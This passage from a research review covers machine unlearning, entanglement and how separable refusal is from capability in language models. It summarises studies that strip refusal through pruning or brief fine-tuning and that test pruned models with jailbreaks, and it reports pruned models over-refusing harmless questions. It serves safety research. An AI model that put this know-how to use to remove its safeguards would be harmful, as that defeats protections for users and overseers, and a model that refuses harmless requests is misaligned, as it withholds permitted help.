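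If we multiply the second number by ten and divide the refusal weight by ten, the model behaves exactly as before, and removing refusal still loses no useful capability. But the centres are ten times further apart, so the entanglement score falls from 800 to 200/25 = 8. The SNIP score of the refusal weight doesn't change, because the weight is ten times smaller and the slope ten times larger. Distances between representations are therefore safest for comparing models of the same design trained on the same data, as in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues. They are a poor basis for concluding that refusal is more entangled than flattery, or that one company's model is more entangled than another's.

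### Forecasting collateral loss from the text alone

If related knowledge tends to rely on the same parts of a model, it may be possible to predict the collateral loss from unlearning using the texts alone. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this in *PreUnlearn* by sorting Wikipedia passages into ten topics and building 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each set separately, using three algorithms. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the passages. Negative preference optimisation works similarly but makes smaller updates as the model forgets. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the original words in the model's predictions, then trains the model to match those adjusted predictions.

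With both models and all three algorithms, unlearning did the most damage on the forget set, less on other passages about the same topic, and the least on other topics. Su and colleagues measured this damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. When Llama unlearned by gradient ascent, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic, and 2.4 times on other topics. The two gentler algorithms raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. For Llama under gradient ascent, Su and colleagues also set multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic, and 2.9 on other topics, so the model did lose some knowledge, but much less than the rise in perplexity might suggest.

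The quantity they tried to forecast was the ratio

ρ = log(perplexity after / before, on other text) / log(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

A value near 0 means the unlearning was selective, and a value of 1 means the model forgot the other text as much as the target. The average figures for Llama under gradient ascent would give about 0.8 for text on the same topic and 0.5 for text on other topics. Dividing by the amount of forgetting makes runs of different strength comparable, though the ratio becomes unstable when an algorithm has caused very little forgetting.

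For each pair of texts, Su and colleagues computed 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary, and the distance between the two sets as measured by a small separate language model. They fitted standard statistical models to these features, separately for each language model and algorithm. The most useful feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets, with closer sets suffering more damage. The best statistical model in each case explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ on topics left out of the fitting, and between 58% and 89% on a tenth topic that they had kept aside entirely. The best statistical model was not always the same one. For Qwen under gradient ascent, one explained 75% of the variation on the tenth topic and another only 26%.

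It is less clear how well the forecasts ranked the pairs. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between forecast and actual damage for UNDIAL on both language models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. In a separate comparison, also on left-out topics, they report 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, and they don't explain the difference. In that comparison, forecasts based only on the distance between centres did as well as those based on all 80 features for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for the other two algorithms.

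PreUnlearn is good evidence that damage correlates with the similarity between texts, but it is only indirect evidence about entanglement, because none of its 80 features describes the inside of the language model. The six models that Wybitul and colleagues compared were all trained on the same articles, so a forecast based only on the articles would be the same for all six, even though the more entangled models suffered more damage. A developer could use text features to predict which forget set is riskier, but not which of two models would be damaged more by unlearning it.

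### Forecasting what survives

In work first posted in October 2025, Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked which facts a model still recalls after unlearning. Their framework, SKEB, starts from a network of names. For the Harry Potter books, it links characters, places and objects that appear together, and for US senators it links names that appear together on Wikipedia. Each question put to the model then gets an entanglement score:

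score = Σ (times the question mentions the name) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name)

A question that mentions only Harry Potter, a central name, scores 1. Adding a minor character two steps away raises the score to 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. The score depends on how many names a question contains and how central they are. It is the same for every model.

Shah and colleagues applied two unlearning algorithms to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The first, WHP, is named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?* by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. WHP trains a copy of the model further on the target text, then compares the copy with the original to find the words most specific to that text. It then trains the model, using ordinary gradient descent, to give generic continuations in their place. The second, GA+KL, uses gradient ascent to make the target text less likely, while penalising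 any change in the model's predictions on a retain set. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far two sets of probabilities differ.

The table gives the correlation between a question's score and the model's recall, which runs from 0 to 1. It also shows what happened when Shah and colleagues reworded questions to raise a low score or lower a high one.

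| | Correlation of score with recall | Recall when they raised low scores | Recall when they lowered high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.12 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Facts with more connections were more likely to survive under WHP. They were less likely to survive under GA+KL, and this held for all four models and both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP covers up the answer but leaves the underlying associations in place, whereas gradient ascent repeatedly damages the parameters that well-connected facts share. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not examine the parameters. The explanation may be simpler: famous characters appear in more of the target passages, so gradient ascent pushes against them more often,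 whether or not they share parameters with anything else.

The rewording experiment is weaker evidence of causation than it appears, because a model can look more knowledgeable just by repeating details that the rewording added to the prompt. One rewrite took a sentence about Hermione protecting her friends during a battle and named the spell, the friends, the house and the battle. Some of the results also conflict with the reversal. Before any rewording, questions with high scores had better recall under GA+KL than questions with low scores, 0.37 against 0.13. The reversal appears among questions of the same style, but not between plain questions and those phrased with an appeal to authority. The appeals to authority had the highest average scores, yet after GA+KL every model recalled more in response to them than to plain questions, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

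Shah and colleagues then built a forecast of which questions a model would still answer factually. They judged it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question that got a factual answer above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. On new questions about the same subjects, the best version reached 0.834, but it also used the algorithm, model size, subject and question style. A simpler version fitted on one subject and tested on the other reached 0.65 to 0.69. Each entanglement measure they tested gave only about 0.51 on its own, presumably in part because a high entanglement score predicts recall under one algorithm and forgetting under the other.

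### What the reversal means for a general predictor

What each fact is entangled with helps explain the reversal. SKEB's network links facts within the subject that the engineers want to remove, so a well-connected Harry Potter fact shares machinery mostly with other Harry Potter facts. Gradient ascent targets all of them, and weakening one may weaken the others. The entanglement argument, by contrast, concerns machinery shared with rewarded skills, which training preserves. A single entanglement score combines a disposition's overlap with what training preserves and its overlap with what training tries to remove, so a general predictor would need to measure the two separately.

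Whether a fact survives a removal procedure is a separate question from how much else the model loses when the fact goes. SKEB forecasts only the first. An entangled fact could be easy to destroy even if destroying it also ruined the facts entangled with it. Results on the trade-off between forgetting and damage have been more consistent than results on survival. More entanglement made the trade-off worse for every algorithm that Zhao and colleagues tried on images, and for all three that Wybitul and colleagues tried on language models. Entanglement therefore looks like a better predictor of how much else the model loses than of how much a given procedure will remove.

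Even so, the size of the effect depends on the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues found that high entanglement especially hurt methods that train the model to give wrong labels to the forget set. They suspect that forcing a wrong label on one image also changes the labels the model gives to similar images it should retain. These methods also did better when the model had memorised the forget set more thoroughly, whereas most algorithms did worse. A predictor fitted to one removal method may therefore fail on another.

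### What a fair test on a disposition would need

The forecasts so far concern facts and Wikipedia passages, and Orgad and colleagues used weight scores to choose what to delete, not to predict how much the deletion would damage the model's other skills. To test the claim about dispositions, researchers could choose perhaps twenty, such as flattery, refusal and habitual hedging, and measure how entangled each is with the model's useful skills. Before removing any, they would publish a predicted ranking of how much each removal will damage those skills. They should also record simpler predictors, such as the similarity between the texts used for removal and the texts used to test capabilities. PreUnlearn shows that such features can predict a lot by themselves, so an entanglement measure is useful only if it improves on them.

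The behaviours would have to be equally strong and equally recent. Two habits that appear in every answer may still differ in strength, because the model may give one a probability of 99% and the other 99.99%. A habit learned in the last hour of training may be fragile only because it is new, while mathematical skill has been reinforced for months. Researchers could plant all the behaviours in one training run, mixing their examples so that each behaviour is followed by the same amount of ordinary training. If they also taught the model some neutral facts in that run, they could check whether a removal method just erases whatever the model learned last. A stronger design would plant one behaviour in several models that differ only in entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues did with knowledge of biology.

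The test would also need several removal methods, such as fine-tuning against the behaviour, gradient ascent and pruning, each tuned equally. Researchers would then compare whole trade-off curves, for example at reductions of 50%, 90% and 99%. They should report each method separately, since averaging could hide a reversal like the one in SKEB. Testing whether the behaviour survives untargeted training needs a separate experiment.

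Finally, the capability tests must be broad enough to detect narrow losses, like the arithmetic errors of the edited OLMo model. They should include skills that are close to the disposition and that the removal method did not try to protect. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights responsible for harmful answers from a Llama model, most of its benchmark scores fell little or not at all, but it refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, compared with 2% before.

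## How far refusal and harmful compliance separate from capability

Engineers can remove a language model's refusals with little loss of its other abilities. It is less clear whether this is because refusal has its own mechanism. Researchers have looked for one, and for a mechanism behind harmful compliance, which means giving a usable answer to a harmful request.

### Weights that only refusal needs

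Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for the weights behind refusal in two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight's importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores ended the refusals, but it also cut the smaller model's average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language from 0.58 to about 0.35, below the score of about 0.38 expected from random guessing.

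They then spared every weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, eliminated most refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. That threshold allows a sizable loss, because a model that falls from 0.58 to 0.5 loses about two-fifths of its margin over guessing. But some removals did far less damage, and at least one left accuracy at 0.58. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal therefore also support general ability, but refusal depends on a small set of other weights that can be removed without destroying that ability.

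Wei and colleagues suggested that the number of weights specific to refusal could indicate how brittle a model's safety training is. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakens refusal, and in their last experiment they tried to prevent this by freezing the weights refusal needs. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests without freezing and 23% with the most freezing they tried. After 100 examples, the figures were 94% and 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. If so, the number of refusal-specific weights may predict how much capability a model loses when refusal is deleted, but not whether refusal will survive further training.

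### Deleting the ability to give harmful answers

Jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, work because a model that refuses can still write the answers. Orgad and colleagues asked whether that ability depends on a separate set of weights. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

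They chose which weights to delete by the signed SNIP score described earlier, computed on harmful answers from copies of each model that no longer refused. They deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model.

Pruning might only make a model refuse more often, so the researchers tested the pruned models under jailbreaks. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically it met the harmful request. When the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer, pruning cut the score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to 0 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Both models lost about four percentage points on trivia questions and four or five on the same six tests that Wei and colleagues used. Instruction-following declined most. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed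 neither the harmful answers nor the other abilities.

Stronger attacks recovered part of the ability. When the researchers also disabled refusal, pruning lowered Llama's score on new harmful requests only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. Pruning worked better on requests from the collection that had supplied the harmful answers, where it could cut Llama's score under the same attack by 82% while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The deleted weights may therefore be partly specific to the kinds of request the team used to find them.

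Deleting weights chosen only from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence, so these weights are not specific to one kind of harm. The method does not find separable weights for everything, because deleting the weights for factual recall damaged other abilities about as fast as it damaged recall.

The deletion was also largely reversible with a little fine-tuning on harmful examples, although some of the restored harmful answers had the right format but no usable content. The pruned models had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge but lost a way to express it.

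### Over-refusal and damage to neighbouring skills

Pruning made the models more cautious, even about harmless questions. Llama began to refuse most requests for ordinary financial advice. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten of these questions at length, but the 14-billion-parameter model apologised first in 73% of cases, which it had never done before pruning. When the researchers asked why a request was harmful, without asking for the harmful content, the pruned Llama refused every time, up from half the time before. The Qwen model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 1% to 99%.

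The team wrote the start of the answer to check whether the models could still explain. On a five-point scale, explanation quality fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and labelled 32% of the harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

### Refusing and generating can each fail alone

Orgad and colleagues found that deleting a language model's weights for harmful answers left it able to refuse, and deleting its weights for refusal left it able to write harmful answers. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. For example, if a brain injury leaves a patient able to understand speech but not produce it, the two abilities might depend on different parts of the brain, or speaking might just be more fragile. A patient with the opposite pattern makes the second explanation much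 less likely.

The mechanism behind refusal is also concentrated in fewer layers than the one behind harmful answers. Deletions confined to a run of consecutive layers making up 11% to 16% of the model affected refusal as much as deletions across all layers. For harmful answers, no run covering a quarter of the layers was enough in any of the three models.

Removing refusal did little damage to the models' general knowledge but considerably weakened their ability to judge harm. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly labelled 99% of harmful requests as harmful. That fell to 18% after one method of removing refusal and to 63% after another. After the more drastic removal, the model labelled a request for help with pirating software as harmful on the grounds that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Llama made the opposite error, labelling many harmless requests as harmful.

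### Separability grew over the stages of training

Orgad and colleagues used versions of the OLMo 3 model that the research institute Ai2 released from successive points in training to see when harmful answers became separable from capability. At each stage, they looked for the deletion that most reduced harmful answers while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. They used the jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the answer, and for the last three stages they repeated the test with refusal disabled.

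| OLMo 3 7B after | Reduction in harmful answers | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Before this stage, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, and its effect shrank by more than half when the researchers disabled refusal. After this stage, pruning also impaired the harmful answers themselves. The apparent decline during reinforcement learning depends on the five-point limit. With a ten-point limit, the last two figures in the right-hand column become 94% and 96%. But OLMo answered fewer than half of the trivia questions correctly to begin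 with, so even five points is more than a tenth of its score.

Other models fit the pattern. With the same limit of five points, the reduction was 47.5% for Llama after pretraining and 92% after its full training. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12% with refusal disabled. Separation also varied with model size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed none, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the most.

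These comparisons do not establish that safety training causes the separation. Each later version of OLMo had received more training of every kind, always in the same order. The Qwen base models were already highly separable before any official safety training. They also already refused some harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained examples of refusal. A controlled experiment would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some with the safety examples and some without.

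If safety training is the cause, the reason may be that preference training penalises harmful answers while rewarding helpful ones, so it tends to change the weights used only for harmful answers and preserve the weights used for both. In that case, training can change entanglement, and a measurement taken after pretraining could be out of date by the time developers release the model.

### Two results against a separate region for safety

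In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's weights that are specific to safety. A direction is a pattern of change across many weights at once. They compared five Llama and Qwen base models with their safety-trained versions and found the directions along which the weights had changed most. All the combinations of these directions form a subspace. If this subspace affected only safety, engineers could fine-tune a model on new data and then filter out the part of the change that had damaged its safety.

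The filter did not work. The researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, and on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful. Mathematics training improved mathematics more within the subspace than within a random subspace of the same size, but harmful training also increased harmfulness more. When they removed the subspace from the mixture's changes to the model, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Tests with models tuned only on safe answers gave the same results. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that these directions are simply the ones in which any training has a large effect.

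They also compared the internal activity that different prompts produced. Two collections of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with mathematics problems. This result need not contradict the pruning studies, because the measure could easily miss a small, separate mechanism like the one those studies found. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each produce activity along 100 equally strong directions, and 99 of these are the same. The measure would give an overlap of 0.99 even if refusal depended entirely on the one direction that differs.

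Refusal does seem to use a faint signal of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal in OLMo 3 runs along a direction in which activity varies very little, in the bottom tenth of those measured. Methods that start from the strongest directions would tend to overlook it. The filtering experiments still matter because they suggest that blocking the directions safety training changed most can't protect safety during fine-tuning without also blocking useful learning.

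Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether searching with different harmful requests identifies the same safety region. They ran each of four published search methods on ten sets of requests, then measured the overlap among the ten resulting regions with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components found in all ten by the number found in any of them. The method that looks for whole layers gave no usable result. For the methods that look for individual weights or neurons, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, and it fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests. A method that searches a small set of added weights had even lower overlap, close to zero for one model.

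Overlap across ten lists is a demanding test. If each list misses a random 10% of a stable region, only about 35% of that region (0.9¹⁰) appears on all ten. Overlaps of 0.28 to 0.72 could occur if each list missed only 3% to 12%. Ten random lists of the same length would have almost nothing in common.

But the misses follow a pattern. Nine of the ten sets came from the same source, and in one test, adding the set from a different source last reduced the overlap by 24%, compared with 3% when the last set added came from the common source. The methods that score individual weights also produced more similar lists when the requests were similar in meaning.

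The drop after excluding general-purpose components is more of a problem for the idea of a separate region. It implies that the components refusal shares with ordinary answers are the most consistent part of the lists, while the refusal-specific ones vary with the examples. Even so, refusal could be separable without having one fixed location. If it depends on a series of steps, disrupting any one of them could disable it, and Orgad and colleagues removed refusal using two sets of weights that barely overlapped. Li and colleagues compared the lists, not the effects of deleting the listed components, and they present their result as a finding about consistency that does not overturn earlier demonstrations.

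### Recognising harm and acting on it

Much of this evidence would make sense if, as suggested earlier, refusal combined recognition of harm, which relies on general understanding, with a small separate link from recognition to refusal. That would explain why Wei and colleagues and Li and colleagues found so many weights with general uses when they searched for refusal weights.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) identifies one direction of internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. The researchers tested each direction separately by giving models harmless requests and asking whether those requests could cause harm. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the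 same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. The models' internal judgement of harm also survived fine-tuning that taught them to accept harmful requests.

The two parts also seem to operate at different depths. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The activity that distinguished harm was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The harm and refusal directions were almost at right angles in every layer. But most unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle alone doesn't establish that either part can work without the other.

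Reblitz-Richardson tested that more directly in OLMo 3. The model's representation of moral content was nearly in its final form by the end of pretraining, but its refusal direction bore little resemblance to anything in the base model. Removing refusal changed the model's accuracy at moral judgement by at most two percentage points. Reblitz-Richardson then copied activity between matched pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying only the moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo 3 apparently depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the model's representation of right and wrong.

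The experiment used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. OLMo is also a weak test case because it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of the tests.

Llama, which refuses far more reliably, did not fit the two-part account so well. Copying moral content affected its refusals about as much as its judgements. When Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal, accuracy at moral judgement fell from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Similarly, when Orgad and colleagues tried to delete Llama's ability to detect harm, its trivia accuracy and the coherence of its writing collapsed along with that ability.

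Pruning harm detection out of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caused only a small loss on trivia, but lowered its average on the six reasoning and language tests from 0.66 to 0.51. The pruned model answered "no" to almost every question about harm, and one of the six tests consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, so the model may have lost the ability to say yes rather than the ability to recognise harm.

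The two-part account therefore fits OLMo well but Llama only partly. In Llama, recognition of harm appears entangled with general understanding, as the account predicts, but the step from recognition to refusal is not fully separate from moral judgement. Someone who measured only general knowledge after removing Llama's refusals would call them separable because they would miss the effect on moral judgement.

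### Separable, or trained briefly and late?

Removing refusal takes little effort and does little damage to a model's capabilities, but these two facts may have different causes. If refusal is separable from capabilities, that would explain why removing it does little damage. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove it, which might be because developers train refusal briefly and near the end, so little later training has reinforced it. A recently trained disposition could be easy to remove even if it shares mechanisms with useful skills, and an older one could be hard to remove even if losing it leaves those skills intact.

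In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) directly varied when models received safety data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (word fragments). The safety data included example refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. During pretraining, some models received this data from the start, some from the 20% or 60% point, and some not at all. Every model then went through the same instruction and safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusal.

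With ordinary text generation, the safest models after the mathematics training were those that first saw safety data about 20% of the way through pretraining, rather than at the start. This suggests that lateness was not the whole problem. Starting from the beginning worked best with a special generation method, in which the model discards continuations it predicts will be harmful. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may integrate more deeply once a model has formed stable representations of language, but they did not measure how much machinery refusal shared with other skills.

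The experiment is evidence against a simple rule that starting safety training earlier is better, but it isn't conclusive, because an earlier start also meant more safety data and all the models received a final round of safety training late. The mathematics training wasn't aimed at removing safety behavior, so the results show how much that behavior erodes by accident, not how hard it is to remove deliberately.

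The pruning results give a stronger reason to doubt that lateness explains the small loss of capability. A model acquires most of what it needs to write harmful answers during pretraining, from the same text that teaches it everything else. Although the model learns this ability early and over a long period, Orgad and colleagues could delete much of it from fully trained models with only a modest loss of capability. In OLMo, that loss shrank as training went on. The loss seems to depend on how the final model organises a behaviour, and an old behaviour can still end up in weights that little else uses.

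Brief, late training remains a plausible explanation for how little effort it takes to remove refusal. Researchers could test this by teaching refusal to several copies of a model at different points in training and for different lengths of time, then fine-tuning each copy to stop refusing. If timing controls the effort, the number of examples needed should rise with the amount of reinforcement, even among copies that lose the same amount of capability when refusal is removed.

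## What is lost when entangled knowledge is removed

Engineers can usually remove a model's tendency to refuse requests without losing much else, but knowledge is harder to remove cleanly. For example, what a model knows about how viruses enter cells and spread can help a doctor explain a vaccine, but it could also help someone start an epidemic. A developer who removes that knowledge to prevent misuse may also make the model less useful for medicine.

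### How far the damage spreads

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how unlearning dangerous biology affects related subjects. The researchers reduced a standard set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about bioweapons to 584 topics and found the Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic. A language model then wrote about 353,000 questions on those articles. The ranking of articles by closeness is imperfect. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the anthrax bacterium ranks third, but a data leak at the genetic-testing company 23andMe ranks seventh.

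All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most on topics near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered as the topics became more distant. The recovery was smooth with one method, while Gradient Difference, which trains in reverse on the target text and normally on other text, caused a steep drop at every distance. Earlier tests of the same eight methods had found little damage, but they used a broad exam in which few questions were close to the target.

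Unlearning one fact can also damage related knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The model could make "Paris" a less likely answer by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the rule that a name should follow "is". Most of the activity inside the model just before the answer was not specific to France, so the training also changed more general parts of the model. By their measure, which compares the weight changes needed to unlearn each fact, the model unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the fact about Paris. Unlearning a fact about a dangerous virus probably damages general ideas about viruses in the same way.

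### Why the damage concentrates near the target

The spillover that Dolgova and Stich derived for a simple linear model shows how much a neighbour suffers. The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. Training in reverse on one example, x_f, changes the weights only in the direction of x_f. Suppose that x_f has length 1 and that this training shifts the model's prediction for it by s. The prediction for another example, x_q, then shifts by s⟨x_q, x_f⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the overlap between the two lists of features. The squared error on x_q rises on average by about

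s²⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the training data grows. If a question about vaccines had an overlap of 0.9 with the forgotten example and a question about allergies had an overlap of 0.3, the vaccine question would suffer nine times as much damage.

Dolgova and Stich compared each unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the deleted data. This matters because a model that had never read any virology would also know less about vaccines, and the unlearning method isn't responsible for that part of the loss.

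They tested the prediction on an image classifier by deleting half of its training photographs of couches. A model retrained without them recognised 99.7% of the remaining couches and 47.4% of the deleted ones. Training in reverse gave 66.6% and 68.6%, so it damaged recognition of the couches it was supposed to keep at least as much as those it was supposed to forget. This damage barely showed in accuracy on all the retained photographs, which was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for the retrained model.

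A common remedy is to train the model on the retained data again. In another simple model, Dolgova and Stich showed that this can restore accuracy on the retained examples but not on new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. By analogy, a language model might relearn a fixed collection of texts about vaccines and still do badly on new questions about vaccines. These experiments used only image classifiers, but the language models that Rinberg and colleagues tested also lost the most accuracy on knowledge close to what was being removed.

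### Six models that differ in entanglement

Similar texts also share words and facts, so these findings don't show that entanglement inside the model causes the damage. To test this, Wybitul and colleagues kept the texts and unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were grouped separately as neighbouring topics, and everything else was knowledge to be retained.

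To separate biology from other knowledge, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. The method reserves a small block of the network for one subject. In this case, the block contained one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the parts that move information between words) and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word's representation. Training then treats articles in three ways:

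- A biology article passes through the whole network, but the resulting correction changes only the biology block.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the biology block is switched off, so the rest of the network has to learn to predict text without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole network in the ordinary way.

The labels do not have to be perfect. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a block reserved for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The unlabelled stories still changed mainly the Spanish block. Their explanation is that once a block begins to specialise, it attracts further learning about its subject. This matters for biology because many medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

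Shilov and colleagues deleted the block after training, which also removed the knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted models that still knew biology but stored it separately to different degrees. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without using any information about where the biology was:

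- Weighted gradient ascent trains in reverse on biology and normally on the retained articles. It pushes hardest against the words that the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation never uses the biology articles. It trains on the retained articles while pushing all the weights away from their original values, so knowledge that the retained articles don't reinforce tends to disappear.
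- Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activity on biology towards random patterns, and holds its activity on the retained articles close to what it was before.

The models were compared after forgetting the same amount, measured as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. A rise of that size means that a model gives the correct next word fragment about a third less probability, on average. The table shows how much more the ordinary model lost than the most separated models.

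| Unlearning method | Loss on retained articles | Loss on neighbouring articles |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| Representation misdirection | about 4 times as much | no clear difference |

The neighbouring articles are the harder test because none of the methods trained on them. Separation still reduced the damage under weighted gradient ascent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove biology but keep medicine. Under representation misdirection, the losses were very small for every model, perhaps too small to reveal a difference.

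The six models fell into two groups, with a large jump in separation between 40% and 60% masking, so the experiment mostly compares three entangled models with three separated ones. In one exception, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the separated group under representation misdirection. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run five times but trained only one model at each level of masking.

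They also acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. One likely candidate is the location of the knowledge. Masking gathers biology into a small, known part of the network, where it might be easier for an unlearning method to damage, whether or not other knowledge uses the same parts. Another is how well the models learned biology, since a subject may be easier to forget if a small block learns it less thoroughly than a whole network does. Comparing each model with its own starting point corrects for different initial scores but can't rule out this second explanation.

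Even so, this is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral loss, because only the models differed. It is unknown whether the effect is as large in a model a thousand times the size.

### How much of the loss is due to the tool

In this experiment, the unlearning method mattered more than the model. Losses on retained articles were roughly a hundred times smaller with representation misdirection than with weight divergence regularisation, whereas separating biology reduced the losses by a factor of four at most. Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues repeated some of their tests on three other models and found that each method produced nearly the same pattern of damage in every model. That doesn't contradict Wybitul and colleagues, since ordinary models trained on similar text may all be about equally entangled. But it suggests that a developer choosing among ordinary models would gain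 more from a better method than from a different model.

Better methods can reduce the damage. Before calculating how to change the weights, Sondej and Yang removed the patterns of activity that recur across many texts, leaving mostly those specific to the target. They stopped their method once the loss on general text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the older methods a rise of 3%. The ratio of these limits matches their headline figure of 30 times less disruption. In a fairer comparison, with every method held to 0.1%, none of the older methods reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. But the loss on general text is an average, so even a very small rise could hide damage to a subject like vaccines.

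Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divided the retained data into an adjacent set, which resembles the target, and a remote set, which doesn't. The first stage of their method makes the model forget the target while holding the loss on the remote set at its original value. This usually worsens performance on the adjacent set, and a second stage then restores it. Each step of the second stage follows the gradient that improves performance on the adjacent set, minus the parts that would change the loss on the target or the remote set.

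A simple version of the second stage kept the average loss on the target constant, but the model began to recognise the target again. For example, if two target photographs each have a loss of 5, and one falls to 0.1 while the other rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now recognises the first photograph. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalised changes in the spread of the losses, using the Wasserstein distance, which is 4.9 in this example.

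In one test, a classifier had to stop labelling aquarium fish as "fish" but keep labelling other fish correctly. The table shows its percentage accuracy on new photographs.

| | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Gradient ascent | 56 | 59 | 81 |
| SalUn | 3 | 35 | 72 |
| DELETE | 1 | 3 | 82 |
| Two-stage method | 2 | 78 | 81 |

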